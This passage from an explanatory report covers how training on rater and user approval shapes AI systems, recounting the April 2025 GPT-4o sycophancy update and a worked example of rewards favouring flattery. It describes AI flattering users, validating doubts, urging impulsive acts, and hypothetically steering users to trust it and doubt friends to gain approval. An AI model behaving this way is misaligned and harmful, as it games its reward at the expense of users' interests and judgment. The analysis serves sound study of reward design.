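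In most cases, picks collected after an intervention also produced better reward estimates, meaning that a vehicle trained on them played well more often. The exception was teaching people to go by total score within the same game. Their picks matched the formula better but produced worse rewards, so closer agreement between raters and the formula doesn't guarantee a better reward.

People in the untrained groups already tended to judge clips by the quality of the decisions. In this game, switching to the formula based on decision quality would therefore be easier than retraining people to fit the usual one. There is little difference between the two formulas for a chatbot that gives single answers, and nobody in these experiments rated such answers. A developer worried that length biases raters could ask them which answer contains fewer errors instead of which one they prefer, but would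 have to test whether the new question removes the bias or introduces another.

The researchers say they changed how people expressed their preferences without changing what they valued. They knew what counted as good in the game because they had taught everyone the point values. Outside the game, a developer who trains raters to judge answers differently can't easily tell whether the raters have become better at reporting what they want or now want something else.

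### When users' approval becomes the reward

Developers can also train a system on ratings from its users. These users rate answers written for them, about their own plans and opinions, so the system can get good ratings by telling them what they want to hear.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

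OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial individually (quoted in Willison, 2025). Together, OpenAI said, the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

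A modest change in rewards can have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 1.5 higher. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the honest answer scores 0.7 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25 higher overall. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores 0.25 higher. Above 40%, the flattering answer earns more, so a system trained to get the highest reward has a reason to flatter whenever it can.

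According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a few testers found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had rated it well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Like the new reward, those tests relied on users' approval, so they couldn't show whether the new version was better for users.

OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The 2026 experiment with varying β gives more controlled evidence about one part of the process. With a fixed β, three quarters of the picks favoured the biased answer, yet the trained model gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time. Training had pushed the model almost entirely toward the kind of answer that won more often, rather than copying the raters'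 mixture of good and bad picks. If users prefer flattery only somewhat more often than honesty, training on their ratings could produce a system that flatters nearly all the time. However, the biases in that experiment were reasoning errors by simulated raters, not a liking for praise.

A system might also earn more approval by changing its users. Suppose 60% of ratings are positive. More accurate answers would raise this to 65%, while encouraging people to trust the system and doubt their friends would raise it to 70%. A reward that only counts positive ratings favours the second approach, even though no one intended it. The program that learned to steer people toward one of two equally good options was rewarded in a similar way, with a point for every desired choice. It needed a great many practice games to learn this, and a popular chatbot also has a great many conversations to learn from.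 OpenAI's account doesn't show that GPT-4o changed what its users wanted in any lasting way.

Asking users a week later whether the advice had helped would reduce the influence of momentary flattery on their answers. But if the system had changed their standards in the meantime, it would have partly produced the evidence of its own success. Developers could instead run an A/B test, randomly assigning users to two versions of a system, and compare outcomes other than approval, such as whether people finished the task they had asked for help with or had to correct a mistake afterwards.
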